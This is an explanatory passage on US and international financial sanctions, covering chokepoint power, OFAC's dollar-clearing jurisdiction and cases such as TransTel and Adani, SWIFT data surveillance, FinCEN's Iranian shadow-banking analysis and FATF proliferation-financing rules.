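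The table covers only foreign suppliers, but a country can also use its own banks. Suppose it spends a tenth of its finance budget abroad. Clayton and colleagues assume that home and foreign services replace each other half as readily as foreign services replace one another. With *e* = 2, exclusion then raises the country's overall cost of finance by about 58 percent if the excluding state controls 99 percent of the foreign supply, 26 percent if it controls 90 percent, and 17 percent if it controls 80 percent. Clayton and colleagues call the fall from 90 to 80 percent "an enormous loss of power", and in this example it removes about a third of the added cost. The fall from 99 to 90 percent, when a first rival wins about a tenth of the market, removes over half.

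*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, argues that most of the loss of American power would come as China's share of world financial services grew from 1 to 10 percent, and that further Chinese gains would matter progressively less. It therefore warns against the comfort American officials take from China's tiny share. The article suggests that Russia's new payment links after 2014 help explain why the sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Energy earnings also cushioned Russia that year, so the links may be only part of the explanation.

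The shares in these calculations come from 2019 trade data, in which the United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of a country's imported financial services. Matvos and Neiman's 77 percent is a share of network centrality, so it can't be used as *s*. Trade data record a dollar loan from a London bank as a British service, even though the loan depends on clearing in New York, so Garofalo and colleagues count the currency of a loan as well as the lender's nationality. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, add that Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger leave aside where in the trade network such power comes from.

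More seriously, the formula assumes that every remaining supplier will serve the excluded customer at the old price. A Chinese provider with a tenth of the market might have room for one small country but not for twenty. Sanctioned banks have also lost yuan correspondents, so a designated bank may be able to use much less of that provider's capacity than its market share suggests.

If small alternatives do reduce power this much, a dominant state has a reason to use its power sparingly. In the simplest version of their model, Clayton and colleagues find that countries expecting coercion would stop using the dominant state's financial services entirely, even though they would all have been better off in a world without coercion. The dominant state can do better by credibly limiting its demands in advance, for instance by submitting to international rules, so that fewer countries build a substitute.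 Jacob Lew, then US Treasury secretary, similarly warned in a 2016 speech, quoted by Garofalo and colleagues, that overusing sanctions could threaten the central role of the American financial system and make later sanctions less effective.

Evidence about sanctioned banks leaves out successful threats, because a bank that gives in keeps its account and is never sanctioned. Clayton and colleagues looked for such cases by using large language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for pressure that governments had threatened but not yet applied. Western companies mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Chinese companies responded to US export controls on semiconductors by spending more on research and development.

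## When clearing a dollar brings a foreign deal under US law

Foreign banks that lent to Russia after 2014 moved into euros partly because a dollar repayment had to go through New York. In the US government's view, that route can be enough to bring a deal between foreigners under US law. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Abely and Anderson (2026) call this claim currency-based jurisdiction, a term they take from the legal scholar Susan Emmenegger and the attorney Florence von Mutzenbecher. Few people dispute that the United States may forbid JPMorgan to handle an Iranian payment, because it is an American bank. Currency-based jurisdiction also makes the foreign company that sent the money liable.

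### From a bank transfer to a violation

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act allows the president to prohibit financial transactions involving any person or property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. President Clinton declared such an emergency over Iran in March 1995 and imposed a broad trade and financial embargo that May. OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, wrote the detailed regulations.

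Those regulations ban the export of services to Iran and treat moving money as a service. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exportation, reexportation, sale or supply of financial services to Iran* applies the ban to direct and indirect transfers to Iran "from the United States or by a U.S. person, wherever located". A New York bank that passes on $1 million for the benefit of someone in Iran is therefore exporting a financial service, even if its customer is a bank in Singapore. Another rule in the Code bars US persons from any dealing related to goods of Iranian origin, and OFAC applies it to banks that process payments for such goods.

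The American bank has broken the rules, and the foreign company is also liable because IEEPA's penalties section, *Penalties* in the U.S. Code (2023), makes it unlawful to "cause a violation" as well as to commit one. On OFAC's reading, a company anywhere in the world causes a violation if its payment order leads a US bank to break the law. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction.

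Suppose the fertilizer in the earlier example came from Iran instead of Belarus, and the seller was a trader in Dubai. JPMorgan and Citi would have handled a payment for Iranian goods. The buyer in Azerbaijan, which has no account at either bank and may not know they were involved, could be liable for causing their violations.

### The licence that let Iranian payments through

For years OFAC chose not to use this power against most dollar trade with Iran. A general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for, let US banks process a payment involving Iran if it went from one non-Iranian foreign bank to another. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Payment and United States dollar clearing transactions involving Iran* (2008) preserves the wording. Bankers called these payments U-turns because they entered the United States from abroad and went out again.

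A Japanese refiner buying Iranian oil, for example, could tell its bank in Tokyo to pay in dollars. The Tokyo bank's correspondent in New York would transfer the money to the New York correspondent of a bank in London, and the London bank would credit the Iranian seller. The US banks could not debit or credit an Iranian account on their own books, but they could lawfully transfer the money between the two foreign banks.

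OFAC closed this route in stages. In September 2006 it excluded Bank Saderat, which the Treasury accused of moving millions of dollars a year to terrorist groups. On November 10, 2008 it revoked the U-turn licence altogether. In *Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2008), OFAC justified the decision as a way to protect the US financial system from illicit Iranian finance. It cited a United Nations resolution from March of that year and a fourth warning about Iran from the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards.

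*Prepared Remarks of Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence Stuart Levey* called the licence the "last general entry point" for Iranian banks to the US financial system. Levey said Iran had used it to solicit foreign banks, sometimes asking them to replace the Iranian bank's name with another bank's name or a code word. Many US banks had stopped accepting the payments in the preceding months. Family remittances and payments for food and medicine remained lawful.

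The refiner's payment was lawful on November 9 and unlawful on November 10, although the banks would have made the same entries in their books on either day. Congress did not have to vote, and because the rule concerned foreign affairs, OFAC did not have to invite public comment or delay its effect. A defender of the practice can argue that OFAC must have believed it had authority over these payments before 2008, since a licence makes sense only if they would otherwise be illegal. Even so, the United States had run a broad embargo against Iran for years while letting other countries pay for Iranian goods in dollars. Export Law Blog's *OFAC Cracks Down on U-Turns* (2008) predicted that the change would mainly push Iran into euros and other currencies.

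### TransTel's 104 transfers

CSE TransTel, a company in Singapore, supplied telecommunications systems to the oil and gas industry. In 2010 and 2011 it agreed to install equipment for several Iranian energy projects, including the South Pars gas field. It paid its suppliers, some of them Iranian, from a dollar account at a bank in Singapore.

The bank was worried about sanctions. In April 2012, in return for continued service, the heads of TransTel and its parent company signed a letter promising not to route Iran-related transactions through the bank. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017), TransTel began breaking the promise less than two months later. By the following March it had sent 104 transfers worth $11.1 million, none of which mentioned Iran.

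| What happened | How OFAC treated it |
|---|---|
| TransTel ordered its Singapore bank to pay a supplier in dollars | The act that caused the later violation |
| Banks in the United States processed the transfer | Export of a financial service from the United States |
| The payment supported an energy project in Iran | The service went to Iran, which the regulations ban |

OFAC calculates the maximum penalty transfer by transfer. A $50,000 payment adds a flat sum of at least $250,000 to the maximum, while a $500,000 payment adds $1 million. For the 104 transfers, the maximum was $38.2 million, more than three times the amount TransTel had sent. OFAC gave credit for cooperation, and the company settled for $12.0 million.

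Commentators noticed how little the case had to do with the United States. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *OFAC Breaks New Ground By Penalizing Non-U.S. Companies* (2017) treated penalizing foreign companies over dollar payments as a new step. The law firm Akin Gump's *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction* pointed out that OFAC had not alleged that US citizens or US goods were involved, or that foreigners had acted while in the United States. OFAC's theory was that a foreign company had caused a foreign bank to cause an American bank to provide a service.

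No court examined this chain of causes. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the companies contains no finding of fault, and the companies waived any later legal objection to it. A company that needs dollars for the rest of its business has a strong reason to accept such terms, so a long list of settlements is weak evidence that the theory would survive a trial.

TransTel is also an easier case for OFAC than many others would be, because its managers knew where the money was going and had lied to their bank, which could have refused the payments if it had known. The legal theory does not require such a lie.

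### How much enforcement rests on the dollar

Abely and Anderson reviewed the 127 enforcement actions that OFAC published during Donald Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency (January 2017 to January 2025). They recorded every link to the United States that OFAC described. The penalties and settlements totaled about $3.16 billion.

| Link to the United States | Actions | Share of penalties and settlements |
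|---|---|---|
| Dollar payments only | 18 (14%) | 39% |
| Dollar payments and, in nearly all cases, another link | 8 (6%) | 21% |
| No reliance on dollar payments | 101 (80%) | 40% |

Currency-based jurisdiction therefore played a part in about 20 percent of the actions, which accounted for about 60 percent of the money. The 39 percent figure better measures what OFAC would lose if courts rejected the claim, because most cases in the second row had other links that might have supported at least part of the penalty.

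A few very large cases drive these shares. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, paid $969 million in a case based on its US customers. Without that case, the actions that used the dollar link would account for more than 85 percent of the money. In the other direction, a settlement of roughly $650 million with Standard Chartered, a British bank, makes up nearly all of the second row. The number of actions is less sensitive to such outliers, and the dollar link's share of actions was about the same under both presidents.

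The first row also includes small companies. The tobacco manufacturer Godfrey Phillips India shipped tobacco from India to North Korea and received payment in dollars through intermediaries outside the United States. It settled for $332,500 in 2023.

OFAC then seemed to stop relying on the dollar alone. Abely and Anderson found that all fifteen actions from the start of Trump's second term to May 15, 2026 involved a US person, conduct in the United States, or both. They did not predict that this restraint would last, and it ended on May 18.

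On May 18, OFAC (2026) announced that Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, would pay $275 million over purchases of liquefied petroleum gas. Adani had bought 35 cargoes from a trader in Dubai who said the gas came from Oman and Iraq. OFAC concluded it came from Iran. US banks had processed $192.1 million in payments for 32 of the cargoes, and OFAC described no other link to the United States. It counted no violations for the other three cargoes, because Adani either never completed the payment or paid entirely in Emirati dirhams.

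The maximum penalty was $384.2 million, exactly twice the dollar payments. The settlement alone was larger than OFAC's total for 2025, which was just over $265 million according to the law firm Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*.

Unlike TransTel, Adani checked the shipping papers and compared the ships and sellers with the US sanctions list. OFAC did not accuse it of knowing that the gas was Iranian. But OFAC called its conduct reckless because it had received several warnings, the prices were suspiciously low, and the papers for the first cargo named a port in Oman that had no facilities for exporting gas in that form. An importer that pays in dollars may therefore need to investigate where its goods come from, even if its own country allows trade with Iran.

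Several later actions in 2026 involved ordinary US links. Willkie's *Wisconsin-based company settles Iran-related apparent violations* (2026) reported a small August settlement with an American maker of scales. In October, Bank of America settled over payments it should have stopped, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026). The Adani case shows that OFAC still considers the dollar link sufficient for jurisdiction, but one case can't establish how often OFAC will rely on it.

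### Dodge's objection

In *Challenging Secondary Sanctions in US Courts* (2024), the law professor William Dodge argues that the practice violates international law and that the president therefore has no authority for it under IEEPA. He uses the example of Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank that US prosecutors indicted in 2019, accusing it of using fraudulent transactions to get Iran the proceeds of its oil and gas sales.

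American courts presume that federal laws do not apply abroad unless Congress indicates otherwise. Dodge thinks that all the charges except bank fraud survive this presumption. The conflict he sees is with customary international law, the rules that come from what states generally do and accept as binding. Under those rules, a country may regulate something only if the country has a genuine connection to it. Conduct or substantial effects on the country's territory can provide that connection.

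The territorial argument for US jurisdiction is that JPMorgan and Citi make the entries on their books in the United States, and the foreign company caused those entries. The US government therefore classes these cases as primary sanctions. The legal scholar Patrick Terry, whom Abely and Anderson quote, replies that clearing is not a substantial part of the underlying deal. TransTel's contracts, equipment and managers were all outside the United States. The territorial argument easily justifies an order to the American banks, but it is weaker as a basis for holding a company in Singapore liable for what those banks did in New York.

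Dodge considers the effects argument more plausible but also rejects it. In *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2026), on the Transnational Litigation Blog, he writes that clearing a payment between foreigners does not disrupt the US financial system. The payment may make US sanctions less effective abroad, but that is not an effect inside the United States.

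One possible reply comes from OFAC, which in 2008 described illicit Iranian finance as a threat to the US financial system itself. That reply works best for payments that deceive American banks about weapons purchases. It fits the Adani case poorly, because the harm OFAC emphasized there was that the purchases earned money for the Iranian government, the kind of foreign effect that Dodge thinks cannot count.

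The president's power under IEEPA covers only persons and property subject to US jurisdiction. Congress can pass a law that violates international law, but courts try to read statutes as consistent with it. Dodge therefore argues that if international law gives the United States no jurisdiction over the foreign company, IEEPA gives the president none either, and Congress would have to grant the power expressly.

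A defender could answer that the dollars in a New York account are property in the United States, whoever ordered the transfer. That would support stopping or freezing the payment. The dispute is over whether it also supports fining the foreign company. Abely and Anderson take no position on whether Dodge is right and describe the critics as few so far.

If Dodge won, the Treasury would lose less power than one might expect from the 60 percent figure. American banks would still have to refuse forbidden payments, and the Treasury could still designate foreign companies or threaten them with bans that need no dollar link. The Treasury would mainly lose the power to fine a foreign company for a payment that had already gone through.

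### Dollars that clear elsewhere

If US jurisdiction depends on the use of a US bank, foreigners might avoid it by moving dollars without one. The Iran regulations apply to a transfer if it comes from the United States or if a US person makes it, wherever that person is.

A transfer between two accounts at Citi in New York still falls under US law because Citi provides the service. Using a Citi branch in Hong Kong would not change this, because a US bank remains a US person abroad. The blocked-property rules in the eCFR expressly cover services by the overseas branches of American companies.

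When both traders have dollar accounts at the same non-American bank in Dubai, no American bank takes part in the payment, so there is no US violation for the traders to have caused. OFAC might argue that the bank originally obtained its dollars through New York, but the traders' payment did not cause that earlier transfer.

Clearing in Hong Kong falls between these cases. Suppose one Chinese bank owes another $5 million at the end of the day, after offsetting hundreds of payments, and settles that balance through New York. One of the payments was $1 million for Iranian gas. Without it, the bank would have owed only $4 million, so OFAC could argue under the ban on indirect transfers that the gas buyer caused a fifth of the transfer. The buyer could reply that no American bank handled a payment for gas. And if other customers' payments had brought the balance to zero, nothing would have moved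 through New York. The ban does not specify how to trace one payment through a net sum.

The law firm MassPoint (2015) reported that some European banks had considered clearing dollars outside US systems. Financier Worldwide's *Will enforcement of US sanctions reshape how US-dollar transactions are cleared?* raised the possibility of a clearing center in a major European city. The host country would apply its own sanctions and money laundering laws there, so customers might only replace US restrictions with local ones.

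An offshore clearing center would still depend on American correspondent banks whenever its members' payments did not balance. The Treasury can threaten those relationships without having to prove that a particular payment passed through them.

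## What payment data lets the United States see

The Treasury has to know about a payment before it can threaten a bank's account or fine a company like TransTel. Officials mostly rely on the messages banks send over SWIFT and on American banks' records of the payments they handle.

### From refusal to subpoena

Investigators wanted SWIFT's records long before 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force asked for access to help it track illicit money. According to Farrell and Newman, SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks that had made the payments. Lenny Schrank, who once ran SWIFT, later recalled that this was when he first thought "that maybe we have some data that authorities would want".

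SWIFT resisted US requests for its payment messages through the 1990s. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena them. SWIFT was in a poor position to resist because it stored its messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in Virginia. The Treasury could therefore demand the records of a payment from Cairo to Frankfurt, since a copy was on American soil. The Treasury kept this operation, the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, secret until The New York Times exposed it in June 2006.

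On January 1, 2010, SWIFT split its storage into an American zone and a European one. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) explains that the program then needed an agreement with the EU to continue as before. EU governments had approved an interim agreement, but the European Parliament rejected it on February 11, which the Green group celebrated in *SWIFT data transfers* (2010) as a victory for democracy. Hillary Clinton and Timothy Geithner, then the secretaries of state and the Treasury, were among the officials who pressed Europe to let the program continue. Parliament accepted a revised agreement in July, and it took effect on August 1.

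Farrell and Newman think that Europe's leading politicians quietly approved of the surveillance as long as the United States shared the results. The later rise in European requests fits this view. European authorities asked the Treasury for 15 searches in the agreement's first six months, or between two and three a month, and 508 in the three years to November 2021, or about 14 a month.

The agreement also survived reports in 2013 that the NSA was separately intercepting SWIFT data. Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, and the Greens complained in *NSA/SWIFT scandal* that the interceptions made a mockery of it. The Lithuanian news site L24 reported that Cecilia Malmström, the EU's home affairs commissioner, accepted American assurances that there had been no breach. The Treasury has since told the Commission that no US agency has collected messages from SWIFT in the EU except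 as the agreement allows. That wording does not rule out that an agency has intercepted messages elsewhere, for instance at a bank.

Laws and regulators helped make this traffic visible. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, argues that four legal processes create the conditions for weaponizing a network: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. Heath's example is SWIFT, and the terms, in their ordinary senses, fit its history. The EU's 1997 competition ruling herded more institutions into one network. SWIFT enclosed messages that banks had once sent over public telegraph and telex lines, so a single organization now held the records. Common message standards made the payments legible by letting computers search them for a name or an account. The 2010 dispute over whose law governed the data was a case of jurisdictional politics. Farrell and Newman describe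 SWIFT's central position mainly as an accidental result of banks' search for efficiency. If Heath is right, different legal choices could have left the Treasury with much less data to examine.

### How the Treasury gets and searches the messages

The Commission's account comes from the sixth joint review of the agreement, which appears to be the latest published. It covers December 2018 to November 2021.

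A request for European data starts with the Treasury's counterterrorism analysts, who decide which messages they need and describe recent threats to justify the choice. Policy staff and lawyers review the draft, and the director of OFAC gives final approval. Europol, the EU's police agency, receives a copy and checks that the request meets the agreement's conditions, including that it is as narrow as possible. The check takes two days on average. Once Europol agrees, SWIFT must hand over the messages, which Europol itself never sees.

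Even a "narrow" request covers a great many people nobody suspects, because it specifies message types and regions instead of named suspects. Each request covers four weeks, and the Treasury made 33 in the three years, skipping three months during the pandemic. The number of messages is secret. The Treasury argues that detailed figures would help terrorists work out which regions and message types to avoid.

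The Treasury, Europol and SWIFT all told the reviewers that the handovers included no data from the Single Euro Payments Area, Europe's common scheme for euro transfers. An ordinary transfer from Paris to Madrid should therefore be missing from the data.

Before searching the messages, an analyst must enter the evidence that connects the subject to terrorism. Three full-time overseers appointed by SWIFT and another from the European Commission can watch the search as it happens, ask for more justification or block it. Analysts ran 29,807 searches in the three years. The overseers checked every one within a working day, questioned 697 and blocked 114 whose search terms they considered too broad. The Treasury shares no results until the overseers have finished.

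The EU's reviewers also examined 20 searches themselves and found nothing wrong, but that is weak evidence on its own. If one search in a hundred broke the rules, a random sample of 20 would still contain no violations about 82 percent of the time. The blocked searches are better evidence that somebody was checking the searches.

The Treasury must delete messages within five years if no analyst has extracted them, but extracted messages have no fixed time limit. A message counts as extracted once an analyst opens it, even if the analyst closes it after a few seconds. The reviewers received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes messages that analysts opened but did not use. The Treasury was working on software to return these messages to the five-year schedule.

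Europol has no role in approving access to the data that SWIFT stores in the United States. That may be a large share, since much of the program's SWIFT data comes from American sources, according to The Hill's *How the US and Europe quietly share data to prevent terrorist attacks*. The article comes from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government agency that spent three years reviewing the program. The overseers check searches of both the American and the European data.

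Europe gets a lot of information in return. During the three years, the Treasury gave European authorities nearly 48,000 leads in response to their requests and almost 11,000 more on its own initiative. It is harder to say how many of them helped, because the Treasury often heard nothing back. About 40 percent of the European requests produced no results, although an investigator can learn even from an empty search that a suspect is avoiding the banks. The Commission says the data helped after a terrorist attack in Vienna.

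OFAC's director approves the requests, but OFAC may not search the messages for ordinary sanctions violations. The agreement limits use of the data to terrorism and its financing, and the Treasury keeps the data separate from its other databases. An analyst could not have searched for TransTel's payments for work on Iranian gas fields without connecting someone involved to terrorism. Every search must also start with a suspect. The program is therefore good for finding associates of people the Treasury already knows about, but much less useful for discovering unknown front companies.

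### The records of American banks

In sanctions cases, officials depend more on the American banks that clear the payments. JPMorgan, handling the fertilizer payment from Azerbaijan to Belarus, would normally see the names of the buyer, the seller and their banks, along with the amount and any stated purpose. It would not see the goods, and it might not know who owned either company.

A bank that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it detects the suspicious facts, and it may detect them long after the payment. Filing a report does not stop the payment. FinCEN can also require American banks to report the correspondent transactions of particular foreign institutions, even when no bank is suspicious.

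Investigators can also demand records from foreign banks. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the Treasury secretary or the attorney general subpoena any foreign bank with a correspondent account in the United States for records relating to that account, even those kept abroad. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 extended this power to any account at such a bank, provided the records concern certain kinds of investigation, such as a federal criminal case. Under the 2020 act, a court cannot quash the subpoena solely because it conflicts with foreign secrecy law.

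If a foreign bank neither complies with a subpoena nor persuades a court to excuse it, the government can order the bank's American correspondents to close its accounts within ten business days. A subpoena to a Dubai bank with an account at JPMorgan could therefore produce the records of a customer who has only ever paid in dirhams, though investigators would have to know which bank to ask. Here the panopticon effect depends on the chokepoint effect, because the bank gives up the records to keep its dollar account.

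| | SWIFT messages | American banks' records |
|---|---|---|
| Payments covered | Many worldwide, including some that involve no American bank | Those that pass through an American bank |
| Permitted use | Terrorism and its financing | Many crimes, including sanctions evasion |
| Usual starting point | A suspect known to officials | A bank's suspicion or a FinCEN reporting order |

### The $9 billion linked to Iran

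FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) used bank records to estimate that about $9 billion of Iranian funds passed through American accounts in 2024. Analysts collected suspicious activity reports filed between February 2024 and July 2025, together with banks' reports on particular foreign institutions. They kept only 2024 payments of at least $500,000 and dropped those whose links to Iran they could not corroborate, which left 2,027 transactions.

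"Shadow banking" here means the front companies, banks and money exchangers that Iran uses to move money around sanctions. Oil buyers, mostly in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, paid companies that FinCEN thinks Iran may control. Shell companies in Hong Kong, usually with accounts at banks in mainland China, sent billions more to other shell companies in Dubai. About $413 million involved companies that may have been buying export-controlled technology for Iran, and that passed money on almost exclusively to electronics and technology firms.

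The $9 billion total is less certain than it sounds. FinCEN's announcement uses the word "potential" in the text but drops it from the headline. Some money may also be counted more than once, because a dollar that moves from an oil company to one shell company and then to another can pass through American accounts at each step. Shell companies sent about $3.4 billion to other shell companies, so the total does not measure Iran's income. But it also leaves out smaller payments and any that no bank reported.

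These payments would have been hard to identify by size. They averaged about $4.4 million, close to the CHIPS average, and there were only about eight per business day, compared with well over a million payments on Fedwire and CHIPS. Checking names against the sanctions list would also have caught few of the companies. One Hong Kong oil company sent nearly $300 million to a shell company between February and August 2024, and OFAC designated it only later. The Singapore subsidiary of a British oil company sent nearly $500 million that year to a company in the Emirates that OFAC also designated later.

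Distance from the customer explains only some of the failures. Two foreign companies sent $534 million to Iran-linked businesses from accounts they held directly at banks in the United States. Those banks could have asked the companies for contracts and ownership papers.

According to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN identifies $9B in alleged Iranian shadow banking* (2025), FinCEN published its analysis on October 23, 2025, almost ten months after the last of the payments. Officials may have acted sooner, because the earliest reports date from February 2024 and investigators could have read them at once. But in June 2025 FinCEN told banks how to recognize Iranian oil smuggling and shadow banking, and its analysis includes reports that banks filed as late as July. Some of the later reports may therefore have come more from banks reviewing past payments than from monitoring payments as they happened.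 FinCEN does not say how many payments banks flagged before the money moved, or how many they refused.

The records were much more useful for reconstructing the network afterwards. 166 companies linked to Iran accounted for 95 percent of the activity, and 96 percent of the money involved a company in Hong Kong, Singapore or the Emirates. OFAC can designate these companies, but many of them were new, and their owners can presumably set up others. A bank with dollar accounts is far harder to replace. According to Banking Exchange, Treasury investigators have since found that the Emirates branch of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, handled $1.8 billion for Iranian shadow networks.

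## How banks are made to look for weapons-related purchases

Like the United States, most countries require their banks to report suspicious payments, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). FATF publishes 40 Recommendations on financial crime, which each government has to turn into national law. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine a bank or a government. Instead, governments inspect one another, and foreign banks may become wary of a country that does badly.

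### From a UN resolution to a bank's computer

The Recommendations cover proliferation financing, the provision of money or financial services for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The core duty comes from United Nations Security Council resolutions. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Resolution 1718 required countries to freeze the assets of people and organizations linked to the North Korean weapons program. Later that year, Resolution 1737 did much the same for Iran. Under Recommendation 7, countries should freeze without delay the assets of anyone listed under such resolutions, and stop others from sending them money.

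The Security Council can therefore change what banks must do without a new agreement at FATF. The UN's financial sanctions over Iran's nuclear program lapsed in October 2023, after which Recommendation 7 covered only North Korea. The sanctions on Iran returned on September 27, 2025, and FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* confirmed that Recommendation 7 applied to them again.

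In October 2020 FATF revised Recommendation 1 to require countries, banks and certain other businesses, such as cryptocurrency exchanges, to assess their proliferation financing risks and take steps to reduce them. It also revised Recommendation 2 to require each country's agencies to cooperate and share information about those risks.

The new duty covers only the risk that somebody will breach, fail to apply or evade the UN sanctions. A bank in Singapore, for example, must consider whether a listed North Korean company is secretly acting through one of its customers. FATF's standards do not require the bank to look for an unlisted company buying missile parts for another country, though national law may.

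### Inspections and lists

FATF's inspections, called mutual evaluations, give each country one set of ratings for technical compliance, meaning whether its laws match the Recommendations. A second set covers effectiveness, since banks may ignore even good laws. The first two reports in a new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, came out of a meeting in October 2025. According to FATF (2025), the new evaluations put more emphasis on results.

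FATF may put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", which commits the government to an action plan with deadlines. FATF (2026) added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June, bringing the list to 22 countries, according to Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026). FATF removed four countries in October. The "black list" is for the worst cases and contains only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

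| Status | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|
| Grey list | Consider FATF's findings when assessing risk |
| Black list: Myanmar | Make banks check customers and payments more closely |
| Black list: Iran | Also apply countermeasures, such as refusing to let Iranian banks open branches |
| Black list: North Korea | Also apply countermeasures, including an end to correspondent relationships with North Korean banks |

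A bank's supervisor may tell it to consider a country's grey-listing, although the listing itself does not oblige foreign banks to do anything. On October 30, 2026, FinCEN told American banks to consider FATF's position on listed countries when they review their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). A correspondent bank in New York might then ask a bank in Iraq for more paperwork, charge it more or close its account.

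FATF warns banks not to cut off entire classes of customers, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta. But ending a relationship with a small foreign bank, known as de-risking, may still be cheaper for the correspondent bank than doing extra checks. It is hard to establish how much business a country loses by being listed by FATF, because the weaknesses that put it on the list would worry foreign banks anyway.

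This pressure is weakest on the countries that pose the greatest proliferation threat. FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, yet its *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) reported that the country's links to the international financial system had grown. Iran agreed to an action plan in 2016 but has not carried out most of it. A government already under heavy sanctions has less foreign banking business to lose than Monaco, which left the grey list in October.

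Large international banks had another reason to start screening. Mallard and Hanson, in *Embedded extraterritoriality*, interviewed compliance officers and former US officials and concluded that American penalties had pushed these banks to automate their checks. One expert recalled that, before a 2005 case against the Dutch bank ABN Amro, the attitude to Iranian payments had been "don't ask, don't tell". Even in a country with poor FATF ratings, a bank may therefore screen carefully for fear of losing its dollar business.

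### How few countries do it well

FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) compiles the ratings of 194 countries and territories as of April 2025. Only 26, or 13 percent, fully complied with Recommendation 7, and 89 complied partially or not at all. Assessors rated 16 percent as highly or substantially effective at applying the UN's proliferation sanctions. The share was 45 percent among FATF's own members and 10 percent among the 156 countries that belong only to its regional bodies.

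That gap matters because a North Korean agent can choose where to open an account. But the ratings apply to national systems and do not measure how much illicit money gets through.

Many governments had done little to assess their exposure to proliferation financing. Nearly half of those that answered FATF's questionnaire did not confirm whether they had any vulnerabilities, and six more had concluded that they had none. Some cited their distance from North Korea or their lack of trade with it. FATF replied that evaders work through intermediaries in third countries, so a lack of direct trade offers little protection.

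North Korea's trade in wigs and false eyelashes shows how ordinary the payments can look. In the first half of 2024, these products made up nearly 60 percent of its exports to a neighboring country, where firms finished and resold them. UN sanctions do not ban buying North Korean wigs, but the trading companies that produce them answer to organizations on the UN sanctions list. The proceeds may therefore support the weapons program, and a foreign buyer may not know it.

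### Checking a name and recognizing a purchase

Screening for names is largely clerical. Software compares the sender and receiver of a payment with the sanctions lists and stops the payment if it finds a match. Variant spellings and common names cause false matches, which staff can often resolve with a date of birth or passport number. The method fails if the listed party uses a company that is not on any list.

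Recognizing a suspicious purchase is much harder, because the goods are often dual-use, with both civilian and weapons uses. In 2021 a company in a free zone in the United Arab Emirates applied to export about $25,000 worth of inverters, devices that convert electric current. The nuclear regulator noticed that the shipping and sales documents listed different sellers and countries of origin. Investigators found that the supposed seller mainly traded in nuts, and that the exporter was a front for a buyer in a high-risk country. They froze three bank accounts holding about $9,500 in total.

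A bank handling the payment for those inverters would have seen a modest transfer between two trading companies. It might have become suspicious if it had known that a nut trader was selling electrical equipment, but a payment message does not have to describe the goods. The regulator had the export application and specialists who knew what the inverters could do.

Authorities can make the bank's job easier by telling it whom to watch. In a French case, two companies were buying American electronic components and reselling them through other firms to a sanctioned company in Russia. France's financial intelligence unit sent banks a "call for vigilance" about a man and his companies. The banks then reported suspicious transactions, and the authorities froze the companies' assets.

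### American alerts on controlled goods

The United States has asked banks to watch for the goods as well. In 2022 FinCEN and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued a joint alert about exports to Russia and Belarus. It listed goods of concern and warning signs, and asked banks to include a specific code in any related suspicious activity report so that analysts could find it. A second alert, in November 2023, extended the request to exports to the rest of the world, with a separate code. WTTL's *BIS Issues GP 10 Guidance to Financial Institutions* quotes Matthew Axelrod, then the senior official for export enforcement, on why banks are useful: "Every export – every single one – has a related financial transaction."

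Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) concedes that exporters generally know more than banks about whether an item is controlled. It asks banks to do different things at different times:

| When | What the bank should do |
|---|---|
| Before taking on a customer, and regularly afterwards | Compare the customer with export-control lists and with trade data on companies that shipped sensitive goods to Russia |
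| Before a payment that probably relates to an export | Check the names of the parties against certain high-risk lists |
| After the payment | Look for warning signs, such as a refusal to name the final user or a last-minute change in the payment's route |

The bureau does not expect banks to look for most warning signs before a transaction goes through. But if a bank finds one afterwards and cannot explain it, the bureau recommends refusing further business with those involved. A bank that goes ahead risks breaking a rule against knowingly financing an illegal export, and "knowing" includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in *Commerce's BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Export Control Compliance* that the guidance appears to be the bureau's first formal indication that it might take action against banks, including foreign ones,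 for breaking export controls directly.

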